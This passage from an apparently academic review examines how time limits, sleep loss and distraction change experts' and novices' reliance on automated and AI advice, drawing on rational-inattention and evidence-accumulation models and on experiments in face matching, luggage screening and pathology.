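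Lehner and colleagues also consider a program that solves every problem the person would have solved. Her second opinion is then of little use, because she would also fail on the problems the program gets wrong. They call the effect of this overlap small, but their comparison also raises the person's accuracy after a rejection. If her underlying accuracy is held at 60 per cent throughout, the overlap lowers her final accuracy by about seven percentage points, to 67 per cent, so she would again do better to accept all the program's answers.

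### Losing evidence and losing deliberation

Limiting how long an expert can view a case reduces the evidence they can gather, while limiting how long they have to answer reduces only their time to deliberate. In the benchmark model, relying more on the algorithm's advice is justified only if the time limit makes the expert's own judgement less accurate.

Even a very short viewing time may not give experts more reason to rely on algorithmic advice. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists judged mammograms about equally well whether they saw them for half a second or gave a first impression with no time limit, which took 5.5 seconds on average. People with no training performed no better than chance in either condition. The radiologists would have had no reason to rely more on a program in the half-second condition, although a full clinical reading might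 have been more accurate than either quick judgement.

If time pressure only stops an expert from deliberating, and her first impression is still right 80 per cent of the time, she should overrule the system that is right 75 per cent of the time. Deferring to it more often under time pressure would suggest heuristic acceptance.

A distracting second task is harder to classify. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of behaviour in traffic, reports that mental load was best modelled as a weaker response to the evidence, but this conclusion rests on a single publication. If it holds elsewhere, distraction has much the same effect as a short viewing time, since people take in less of the evidence.

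### Attention as a cost

The benchmark treats the person's accuracy as fixed. In economic models of rational inattention, people choose how accurate to be by weighing the benefit of looking closely against the effort it takes. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use such a model to study what happens when a machine supplies part of the information without any effort from the person.

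In their model a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. The person pays a price λ (lambda) for each unit of uncertainty that she removes by looking, and hurry or a second task raises that price. Before looking, she thinks one answer is correct with probability μ (mu). If she spends her attention as well as possible, the chance that she ends up choosing that answer is:

p = μ / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − μ) / (e^(1/λ) − 1)

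Values above 1 count as 1, and values below 0 count as 0. If she starts out 70 per cent sure of the favoured answer, the formula gives 0.93 at λ = 1, so she still checks, and she chooses the other answer in 7 per cent of cases. At λ = 2 it gives 1.32, so she takes the favoured answer without checking. She stops checking once λ passes 1.18. Her accuracy is 73 per cent at λ = 1 and 70 per cent at λ = 2, so she loses little by not checking at these values of λ.

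More generally, she checks only if she is unsure enough, which means a starting belief between 27 and 73 per cent at λ = 1, and between 38 and 62 per cent at λ = 2. Hurry therefore pushes her towards whatever she believed beforehand. She will fall back on experience if that is where her belief came from, but will accept the machine's answer if the belief came from the machine. Predicting which she will do with this model requires specifying the source of her belief.

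The machine in the main version of the model is accurate but incomplete. For example, a disease might be present only when two signs are present. A program detects the first sign perfectly but leaves the second to the doctor. If the program doesn't find the first sign, she can rule out the disease. If it does, the disease is more likely, but she still has to decide whether to look for the second.

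Boyacı and colleagues prove that this help always raises overall accuracy. With λ = 1 and a disease that half of the patients have, the doctor working alone is right 73 per cent of the time. If the program rules out the disease in 20 per cent of patients, she makes no mistakes on those. Among the remaining patients, the probability of disease rises to 62.5 per cent and she is still right 73 per cent of the time, so her overall accuracy rises to about 78 per cent.

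One kind of error can still become more common. In the same example, missed cases fall from 13 to 5 per cent of all patients, but false alarms rise from 13 to 17 per cent. When the program reports the first sign, the doctor already thinks disease more likely and needs less evidence of the second sign to diagnose it. An observer who counted only false alarms might conclude that the program had made her careless, although she is using her attention as well as she can.

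The program can also make her work harder. Suppose 30 per cent of patients have the disease and the program correctly rules it out for 40 per cent of all patients, which leaves the rest with an even chance of having it. When checking is easy (λ = 0.5), the doctor checks with or without the program, which cuts her expected effort from 0.12 to 0.10, in the same units as the reward. When checking is hard (λ = 2), a doctor working alone would not check at all and would tell every patient that they were healthy. With the program, a positive report makes her uncertain enough to check, and her expected effort rises from zero to 0.04. *Human and Machine* gives time pressure and multitasking as examples of constraints under which this can happen. A machine can therefore lead someone who is short of time to examine cases she would otherwise have ignored.

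This main version cannot produce the usual kind of commission error, because the machine is never wrong. In an appendix, Boyacı and colleagues add mistrust and let the machine make mistakes. Accuracy still improves. Missed cases may now also become more common, but the two kinds of error never increase together.

Those results don't protect someone who overestimates the machine. At λ = 1, a person with no initial opinion would be right 73 per cent of the time alone. If she believes that a system is right 95 per cent of the time, she accepts its answer without looking. If the system is really right only 60 per cent of the time, she will also be right only 60 per cent of the time. *Beyond the Black Box*, a later paper by the same three economists, models people who are unsure of the machine's quality and learn about it from its explanations.

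Time pressure could make such misjudgements last longer. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that operators with a heavy workload may stop tracking a system's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it. An expert could then weigh the advice sensibly but use an outdated estimate of its reliability. The paper's experiment gave people only one task, so it did not test the effect of workload.

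### Advice as a head start or as evidence

Rational inattention describes which choices are worth making, but not how a decision unfolds over a few seconds. Psychologists describe that process with evidence-accumulation models, in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until the total for one reaches a threshold, and then gives that answer. A higher threshold makes people slower and more accurate. Researchers estimate the thresholds and the speed of accumulation from both people's choices and their response times.

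Advice can enter an evidence-accumulation model in two main ways. It can shift the starting point toward the recommended answer, or it can change the rate at which evidence builds up. The difference matters a good deal under time pressure. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an answer needs 100 points of evidence and the scene supplies 20 points a second. Advice adds either a head start of 30 points or an extra 10 points a second. Time pressure can lower the threshold to 50 points by reducing deliberation, or cut the scene's supply to 10 points a second by reducing the available evidence.

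| Condition | Advice's share of the evidence, as a head start | Advice's share, as a faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 30% | 33% |
| Less deliberation | 60% | 33% |
| Less evidence | 30% | 50% |

A person who treats advice as a head start is therefore more vulnerable to a short answering time, while one who treats it as continuing evidence is more vulnerable to a poor view. Real models also include random variation, but this is the basic reason two experiments on "time pressure" could reach different results with the same people and the same program.

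Some evidence suggests that experts and novices lose different amounts when a view is cut short. In *Badminton expertise shapes cue extraction and evidence accumulation during perceptual prediction*, experts accumulated evidence faster with each additional stage of a movement they saw, while novices improved only at the last stage. Cutting the view back from the middle stage to the first would therefore have slowed evidence accumulation only for the experts.

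The most detailed application to automated advice comes from simulated air traffic control. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, asked 24 students and members of the public to judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close. Each made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89 to 94 per cent, and wrong advice lowered it from 89 to 73 per cent. With the aid, participants were right about 92 per cent of the time overall, slightly more often than either they or the aid would have been alone.

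Participants who answered correctly despite wrong advice took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds on matched trials without the aid. Correct advice did not make them faster. In the model that fitted these results, advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer and did little to speed it up for the recommended one. The data did not support a version in which advice gave an initial boost. Advice alone was therefore too weak to reach the threshold, and participants still had to look at the aircraft before they could answer.

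Strickland and colleagues warn that imperfect aids used in this way may take up valuable time when people are hurried. Their own participants were not very hurried, as they had eight seconds for each decision and failed to answer only 0.17 per cent of the time. They also had a strong incentive to be careful, because the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times as large as the penalty for rejecting right advice.

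People seem to rely more directly on advice from a more reliable aid. In a second air-traffic experiment, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, compared aids that were right 75 and 95 per cent of the time. Participants mostly treated the weaker aid as an adviser, but they accumulated evidence directly from the stronger aid's recommendations. Those who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. The pattern broadly fits reliability weighting. If advice counts as evidence in its own right, people working in a hurry with a low enough decision threshold could settle on an answer from the advice before they have taken in much of the scene. This is most likely with the systems that people have most reason to trust.

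In another experiment, reported in the master's thesis *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Advice acted mainly by shifting the starting point of the decision, which supports the head-start account. When people had enough time, poor AI advice pushed them towards the opposite answer. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not make people rely more on good AI advice. These results conflict with the idea that scepticism is intuitive, because the doubt appeared when people had time to think. However, the participants were not experts.

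The two accounts could both be right for their own tasks, which differed in the material, the advice and the time allowed. Different models also sometimes fit the same choices and response times equally well, so a good fit is weaker evidence about the mental process than it may appear. In *Knowing When to Move*, for example, choices and response times could not distinguish between two versions of an accumulation model, and only people's confidence ratings favoured one of them.

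Accumulation models also need many quick decisions from each person, usually between two answers. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) showed that researchers can get such data from working specialists by having pathology residents and faculty identify cancer cells in images. Such data would be much harder to get for a diagnosis that takes ten minutes and involves searching through records. In that kind of diagnosis, the expert chooses what to look at next, so advice can change where she looks as well as how she weighs what she finds.

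## Laboratory experiments on time limits, lost sleep and double tasks

Most laboratory experiments on automated advice under time pressure have used students or members of the public, who usually learn the task on the day. These participants have no trained intuition, so the results cannot show whether an expert's first reaction is doubt. They do show how time pressure affects people when skill plays little part, and both heuristic acceptance and reliability weighting make predictions about novices.

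### A shorter look at two faces

Staff who check passports must decide whether a photograph shows the person in front of them. Most people are poor at this when they do not know the face, and good facial recognition software now does much better. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) recruited 129 people online and showed each of them 78 pairs of faces. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants said whether the photographs showed the same person and how sure they were, saw a recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The time limit applied only to viewing, so it reduced the evidence participants had but still left them time to deliberate. The system was a simulation that made errors on six of the 78 pairs, and participants knew it was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

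Shorter viewing made people's own answers less accurate, with about 68 per cent correct after 10 seconds and 63 per cent after 2. With the system's help they reached 79.8 and 77.6 per cent, so the advice more than halved the gap between the two conditions. Participants changed their answer on 14.8 per cent of pairs in the 10-second condition and 17.7 per cent in the 2-second condition, almost always towards the system's answer.

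Hua and colleagues take this as greater reliance under time pressure, but they also point out that hurried participants had more wrong answers to change. That probably explains most of the rise, based on a rough calculation that assumes participants were initially right on half of the pairs that the system got wrong. On that assumption, they disagreed with the system on about 37 per cent of pairs after 2 seconds and 32 per cent after 10, but switched to its answer at nearly the same rate, in 48 and 46 per cent of those disagreements.

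If human and system errors were independent, the system was right in about 88 per cent of disagreements after 2 seconds and 85 per cent after 10, so participants would have done best to accept its answer every time. They did so in only about half of the disagreements, and their final accuracy was at least 12 points below the system's in every condition. This fits the usual definition of algorithm aversion, even though the same people also adopted some of the system's mistakes.

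Participants' confidence predicted whether they changed their answer much better than viewing time did. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer on 30 per cent of the pairs where they had called their first answer a guess, 16 per cent where they had said "probably" and 7 per cent where they had said "definitely". When the system was wrong, the figures were almost the same, at 33, 15 and 7 per cent. People relied on the system more when they felt unsure, as reliability weighting predicts, but they do not seem to have noticed when it was wrong. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they should overrule the system, since even their "definite" first answers were right only 74 per cent of the time.

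When the system gave wrong advice about a pair, participants lost 44 per cent of their initial accuracy in the 2-second condition, 45 per cent in the 5-second condition and 31 per cent in the 10-second one. Hua and colleagues had predicted that wrong advice would do more harm under greater time pressure, but the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant.

This was a weak test because the system made only two errors in each condition. A participant could therefore score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent on them, and an error could not mislead anyone whose first answer to that pair was already wrong. The 129 participants switched to a wrong answer 138 times in total, or about 46 times per condition. With counts this small, an experiment could easily miss a real increase of a third. Adding errors to the same 78 pairs would have made the system less accurate than systems in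 use, so a better test needs many more pairs.

In an earlier experiment with another set of faces, Hua and colleagues found the same pattern, but the effects were not significant despite a large sample. They suspect the task was too easy, because participants did unexpectedly well without help. If so, the null result fits reliability weighting, which predicts little change in reliance when people can still do the task in a hurry. The significant result came from their second attempt, with a task chosen to make an effect easier to detect.

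Few if any of the participants matched faces for a living. That may matter less than in other fields, because earlier research found that professionals with face-matching experience can be no better than novices, although highly trained facial examiners are better. The job probably gives little of the feedback people need to develop intuition, since an officer who lets an impostor through will rarely hear about it.

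### When hurry helps

A deadline might improve the results of people who underuse a good system by discouraging them from second-guessing it. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, using a simulated drone task in which participants searched for targets with an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended more on the aid. This improved joint performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when its reliability was low.

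In another experiment by Rice and Keller from the same year, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to follow its advice, and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice (2013) summarise this experiment in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* and report one of their own, which varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. That makes sense if people can find an easy target at a glance, because they would then gain little by deferring to the aid.

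The low-reliability result is some of the better laboratory evidence for heuristic acceptance. It is not conclusive, because time pressure also makes people's own search worse, which could justify relying more on even a poor aid. Participants would probably have performed somewhat worse if they had ignored the aid.

Later experiments on luggage screening did not find the benefit. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image for a gun or a knife. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each person inspected. In half the trials, an aid indicated beforehand whether the bag held a threat. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

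Accuracy was 90.4 per cent with the longer time limit and 83.7 per cent with the shorter one, and there was no sign that hurried participants depended more on the aid. Across both time limits, people did slightly worse with the aid (86.3 per cent) than without it (88.3 per cent). They stopped searching safe bags earlier with the aid, but this effect was no stronger under time pressure.

Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons for the contrast with Rice's results. The earlier studies imposed much tighter limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy and the aid only moderately reliable, so it was sensible not to rely on it too much. This explanation fits the participants who had 10 seconds well, but is less convincing for those who had 5, because their ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones had fallen below the aid's (a sensitivity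 of 1.96, compared with 2.59). By that measure they had good reason to rely on the aid more, although their simple accuracy nearly matched the aid's.

Time pressure in this experiment mainly caused missed weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4 points on safe bags. However, unanswered trials counted as "no threat", so some of these misses may have been unfinished searches. Choudhury and colleagues' experiment had the same problem, since unrecorded decisions counted as rejections of the advice.

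A highly reliable aid can offset the effects of time pressure. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made participants less sensitive to the targets when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image under time pressure, and also less when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its recommendations without checking them thoroughly. They never matched the sensitivity of the aid alone.

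### Advice before or after one's own judgement

The effect of a deadline can depend on when people see the advice. In two luggage-screening experiments, participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray and worked without an aid, with a highly reliable one or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and the shorter limit lowered performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit lowered performance only for people without an aid. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

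One possible explanation is that people who have just had a poor look at a bag know it was poor and can let the advice decide. Hua and colleagues' participants also saw the advice second and recovered much of what they lost through short viewing. When advice comes first, people have to decide how much to search before they know how well the search will go. But the two luggage experiments tested separate groups of people, so they do not isolate the effect of order as cleanly as one experiment with both orders would.

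Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared online participants who saw an AI's recommendation alongside each puzzle with others who saw it only after giving their own answer. Participants prescribed medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine earned 1 point, one that worked but addressed fewer symptoms earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, for an average score of 0.70.

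Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session, and the other gave a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time ran out, though participants could take longer. The clocks discouraged participants from spending time on the evidence but left all of it in view, whereas Hua and colleagues removed their evidence, the faces, altogether.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without the clocks. Over-reliance meant giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was not the best one, so it includes cases where people would have given that answer anyway. Under time pressure, over-reliance rose from 41 to 59 per cent among those who saw the advice first and from 36 to 44 per cent among those who answered first. Swaroop and colleagues describe the second increase as marginal.

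Much of this increase may have been reasonable. Without AI, participants scored 0.66 when they had no clocks and 0.51 when they did, so the AI's 0.70 was slightly better than an unhurried person's score but far better than a hurried person's. With the advice shown first, average scores fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the time per puzzle dropped from 76 to 41 seconds. Participants accepted more bad recommendations but lost little overall, as reliability weighting predicts when hurrying lowers unaided scores this much.

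The measure also mixes two kinds of behaviour. Half of the bad recommendations were for medicines that worked, which participants could easily confirm. A hurried person might check such a recommendation, find it good enough and not look for a better one. This counts as over-reliance, but it is a milder lapse than accepting a wrong medicine without checking.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a less clear result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51 per cent without the clocks and 56 per cent with them, not a significant difference. People kept up their pace after a timed block ended, so the untimed blocks were no longer a good comparison. Other experiments that put the same people through fast and slow conditions could underestimate the effect of time pressure for the same reason,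 unless the time limit directly controls how long people see the evidence.

Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied on the advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second, but personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who they would be. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people prone to over-reliance scored about 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that making people answer first can help some of them under time pressure, even though it takes longer.

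Limiting the time to observe a problem and limiting the time to make the final decision can have opposite effects on how much people rely on AI advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had to observe a problem and the time they had to reconsider it after the AI's suggestion. The effect of a shorter observation time depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision.

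This is the direction that intuitive scepticism predicts, but it is poor evidence that people's first reaction was doubt. Participants generally kept their initial answers, which takes less effort than changing them, so a short final stage would reduce switching even if people had no opinion of the AI. The easiest choice may be to keep whatever answer is already in place, which could be the machine's if the advice comes first and is more likely to be the person's own if they answer before seeing it.

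Explaining the advice better does not seem to offset time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's recommendation within 12 or 25 seconds. Under the shorter limit, people accepted and rejected the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. A more transparent aid, which revealed more about the basis for its advice, improved accuracy in general but did not prevent the harm from time pressure. Transparent advice gives people more to read and think about when they are already short of time.

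### Following an algorithm without working faster

Many workers have no fixed deadline but face a queue. Clare Snyder, Samantha Keppler and Stephen Leider reproduced this kind of pressure in *Algorithm Reliance*, an experiment in which participants served customers by making recommendations. The researchers varied how heavy the load of customers was and whether participants had a superior algorithm, an inferior one or none. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

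Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the load was high and when the algorithm was superior. Those with the superior algorithm made better recommendations than those without one, while those with the inferior algorithm did slightly worse. Having an algorithm got customers through faster only when the load was high and the algorithm was superior, although participants would have gained from working faster in every condition.

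A worker given advice decides whether to follow it and how long to think first. If working out a recommendation takes 30 seconds and comparing it with the algorithm's takes another 10, a worker who does both before adopting the algorithm's answer spends 10 seconds more than working alone. The algorithm saves time only if the worker skips some of the thinking, and the researchers found that people were reluctant to use it for fast decisions.

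This reluctance weakened with experience when participants had both a heavy load and a superior algorithm. In later periods, they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm's advice and worked especially quickly. Snyder explains that workers need time to learn that an algorithm performs well before they will take its advice quickly. Their growing reliance was justified because the algorithm was good, but the same habit could make people slow to notice if a good algorithm later began to fail.

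Asking a machine for help more often is different from accepting its answers more readily. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants plan strikes by matching missiles to missions, and tightened the timing requirements towards the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but the researchers found no significant change in how they approached the problem. Because the pressure always came late, practice with the tool may explain some of the increase.

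### More than 20 hours awake

In an experiment with 32 engineering students, tired students checked an automated aid's advice more, even though lack of sleep also reduces the attention available for checking. The students supervised a simulated life-support system in which valves leaked and other faults occurred. The aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow readings and graphs. For half of them, the aid would also carry out the repair once they had confirmed it.

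Each student worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half of the students faced that mistake during the day and half at night.

Seven of 16 students accepted the wrong diagnosis by day, but only 1 of 16 did at night. Students also checked more carefully at night in general. They opened 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent by day, and waited 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 by day. Among students given the wrong diagnosis by day, those who accepted it had opened only 61.5 per cent of the readings needed to check it, while those who rejected it had opened all of them. Most of the errors therefore seem to have come from incomplete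 checking, the first of the two lapses in Skitka's definition of a commission error.

The extra care had drawbacks. The students also had to click on an icon whenever it appeared, and at night they became slower at this as the session went on, even with the aid's help. They rated the night session as harder work. Those whose aid carried out repairs were also slower to identify faults at night once they had to work without it. Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control would explain this pattern. It holds that people under strain protect the goal they consider most important by working harder at it and letting lesser goals slip.

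The aid gave each student only one wrong diagnosis, so the central comparison rests on eight errors. An exact test gives about a 4 per cent chance of a difference this large if sleep loss had no effect, and one fewer error by day would have raised that to about 8 per cent. The setting also favoured caution, because the researchers had warned the students to check the aid's diagnoses and the students could take a few extra seconds to do so. A tired doctor with patients waiting may know just as well that she should be careful but have no time to compensate.

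### Second tasks, interruptions and willpower

People seem to handle a second task differently from lost sleep. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. In the classic experiments, participants controlled a simulated aircraft by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They often missed the automation's failures, although people usually noticed them when watching the gauges was their only job. It is understandable to put the manual tasks first, because they go wrong at once without attention, while the automation rarely fails. The sleepless students did the opposite and kept up their checks at the expense of the side task.

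Lyell and colleagues found no effect of interruptions or greater complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing. Their participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree, who knew much more about the task than most laboratory volunteers. Students had to consider six pieces of information in the simple cases, including three medicines to prescribe, and 17 in the complex cases, including eight medicines. In some simple cases, the software interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose, which required them to find and remember three more facts.

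Each case contained one dangerous prescription. When the decision support failed to flag it, students missed it in 79 per cent of simple cases, 79 per cent of interrupted cases and 75 per cent of complex ones. After a false alert, they left out a safe medicine in 69 per cent of simple cases, 60 per cent of interrupted cases and 64 per cent of complex ones. None of the differences was significant.

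These results are weaker evidence about mental load than they appear, because the complex cases were barely harder than the simple ones. Without decision support, students missed the dangerous prescription in 46 per cent of the simple cases and 48 per cent of the complex ones. An interruption also makes different demands from a continuous second task. Once the students had calculated the dose, they could return to the drug reference with their full attention, whereas someone flying an aircraft by hand has to check the gauges at the same time.

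According to ego depletion, a more general theory that Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998, acts of self-control draw on a limited supply of willpower, so people do worse on a later task that also requires self-control. If checking a machine's advice requires self-control, experts should accept more of that advice after any long spell of demanding work, such as a morning of difficult decisions.

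Attempts to replicate ego depletion have mostly failed. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people with the same procedure and found an average effect close to zero. A 2021 project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people also found an effect close to zero. Ego depletion is therefore a poor basis for predicting how people will treat algorithmic advice late in a working day. These failures do not cast doubt on the effects of sleep loss or of doing two things at once, which researchers can observe directly in slower reactions and missed signals.

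The table lists the main results. Reliance clearly fell in only two cases, when people had less time to reconsider an answer they had already given and when they had gone without sleep.

| Study | What was limited or added | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Viewing time: 2, 5 or 10 seconds | More changes towards the advice; no significant rise in accepting wrong advice |
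| Rice and colleagues | Time to evaluate the aid's recommendations | More dependence; better results with a reliable aid, worse with an unreliable one |
| Tunstall and Rice | Time to search for easy or difficult targets | Smaller benefit from hurry when targets were easy to find |
| Rieger and colleagues | Time per X-ray: 5 or 10 seconds | No evidence of more dependence; lower accuracy with or without the aid |
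| Luggage screening, advice first | Time per X-ray: 4.5 or 9 seconds | Worse results with or without an aid |
| Luggage screening, advice second | Time per X-ray: 4.5 or 9 seconds | Worse results only without an aid |
| Rieger and Manzey | Time to search a simulated medical image | Less searching; a reliable aid offset the harm from hurry |
| Swaroop and colleagues, alternating blocks | Visible clocks, with no enforced limit per puzzle | No significant rise in over-reliance |
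| Swaroop and colleagues, separate groups | Visible clocks, with no enforced limit per puzzle | More over-reliance when advice came first; marginal rise when it came second |
| Cao and colleagues | Observation time and final decision time, varied separately | Mixed effect of less observation time; less reliance with less time for the final decision |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Time to accept or reject advice: 12 or 25 seconds | Less accurate use of the advice |
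| *Algorithm Reliance* | Heavier load of customers | More use of the advice; faster service only with a superior algorithm |
| Boussemart and colleagues | Tighter mission timing | More calls to the automation; no significant change in strategy |
| Sleep-loss experiment | More than 20 hours awake | More checking and fewer commission errors; slower responses on a second task |
| Lyell and colleagues | Interruptions or more complex cases | No significant change in automation bias |

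## Experiments with working experts under a time limit

Very few researchers have given practising professionals automated advice and varied how much time they had. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues has the most complete design, because the same experts worked with and without an AI, and with and without a countdown. Studies of trauma doctors, pilots and programmers each lack at least one of those comparisons.

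### A brief look at a slide

Of the 28 people who completed the pathology experiment, 25 were pathologists, two were residents and one was a non-physician member of the pathology staff. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience and only two had less than five. They estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or bowel tissue, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen.

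The AI was a real program that detected cells and calculated the share from its counts. Rosbach and colleagues had trained it on only one of the three image collections they used. It was very accurate on about half of the images, but its estimates for the rest were substantially too high or too low. Experts could check its output by switching on coloured dots that marked the cells it had detected.

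In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. A standard model of keyboard and mouse use put the minimum time for entering an estimate at about seven seconds, but pilot participants found that too short, so Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues chose ten (*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 2024). After seven and a half seconds, the screen blurred both the tissue and the AI's advice, but experts could still submit an answer after the countdown ended. The countdown therefore mainly limited how long they could look at the evidence. It probably also discouraged long reflection, since a progress bar turned redder as the time ran out.

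The table shows the main results. Errors are in percentage points, the distance between an estimate and the true share of tumour cells.

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
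| Regression weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Regression weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Confidence with AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.63 |

The AI made experts more accurate overall. The countdown made them less accurate when they worked alone, although this result was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.045). With the AI's help, the drop was smaller and not significant.

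The AI looks less helpful when answers are judged right or wrong by the 25 per cent threshold that Rosbach and colleagues used. Experts moved to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of the 560 estimates they made with its help, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a right answer in 38. Average error still fell, because experts also made many useful adjustments that did not cross the threshold.

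In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, their first report of the experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) describe the pathologists as largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted them. That may be true, but 67 is a small number only if the AI contradicted the pathologists often, and the researchers don't report how often it did.

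### Nineteen errors in each condition

The countdown may have changed how often wrong advice misled people, even though the count was 19 both with and without it. If every estimate is treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about four percentage points fewer negative consultations under the countdown to about four points more. The rate was 7 per cent, so time pressure could have raised or lowered it by half without a detectable difference in the results.

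Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The average error was 8.4 points larger in the 19 cases under the countdown than in the 19 without it. But errors varied widely within both groups, and the same rough method gives an interval for the difference from about 4 points smaller to 21 points larger. The two groups may also involve different images, so a few images on which the AI made large errors could account for the gap.

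Some of the 38 errors may be ordinary variation between the two sessions, because nobody judged the images twice without advice. Rosbach and colleagues have published the recorded estimates, so someone could partly check this by counting how often experts abandoned a right answer when the AI was also right. That count would probably understate how much experts vary on their own, since an AI that agrees with them should make them less likely to change their answers.

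### Whether hurried experts relied on the AI more

The evidence on reliance is stronger than the evidence on errors because it uses nearly all of the estimates. The average normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017). In the regressions, experts gave their own first estimate clearly more weight than the AI's when there was no countdown, but weighted the two almost equally when there was one.

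Experts gave the AI more weight under the countdown, which is the opposite of what intuitive scepticism predicts. Heuristic acceptance predicts a rise, but so does reliability weighting, because the countdown also made the experts' own estimates worse. A rough calculation shows how large a rise would have been reasonable. When two estimates err independently, the most accurate average gives each a weight inversely proportional to its squared error. With the regression weights rescaled to add up to 1, the AI's weight without the countdown was 0.42. Experts' unaided error was 13 per cent larger under the countdown, so its square was 27 per cent larger. If 0.42 was the right weight without the countdown, the right weight with it would be 0.48, and the experts' actual weight was 0.49.

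The close match is partly luck, since the 13 per cent is itself uncertain and the experts and the AI may have erred on the same images. Still, the experts had a poorer view of the tissue, which would justify about as large an increase in reliance on the AI as they showed, so the increase need not have come from carelessness.

The increase may also be smaller than it looks. Both measures compare the final estimate with one the expert made two weeks earlier, but an expert who sees the image again forms a new impression. If hurried impressions vary more from one occasion to the next, the old estimate will predict the new one less well. The regression will then give the old estimate less weight, and may shift some of that weight to the AI's figure, even if the expert relies on the AI no more than before. More erratic answers would raise the normalised weight too.

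Experts followed good advice more closely than bad advice. The AI's estimate had a regression weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues stress that even poor advice had a significant influence. Some of the difference would arise even if experts had no skill at spotting bad advice, because an expert whose first estimate was badly wrong will tend to come closer to the truth on a second look, and so closer to an accurate AI. The analysis also combines timed and untimed images, so it cannot show whether the countdown made experts worse at telling good advice from bad.

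### Experience under the countdown

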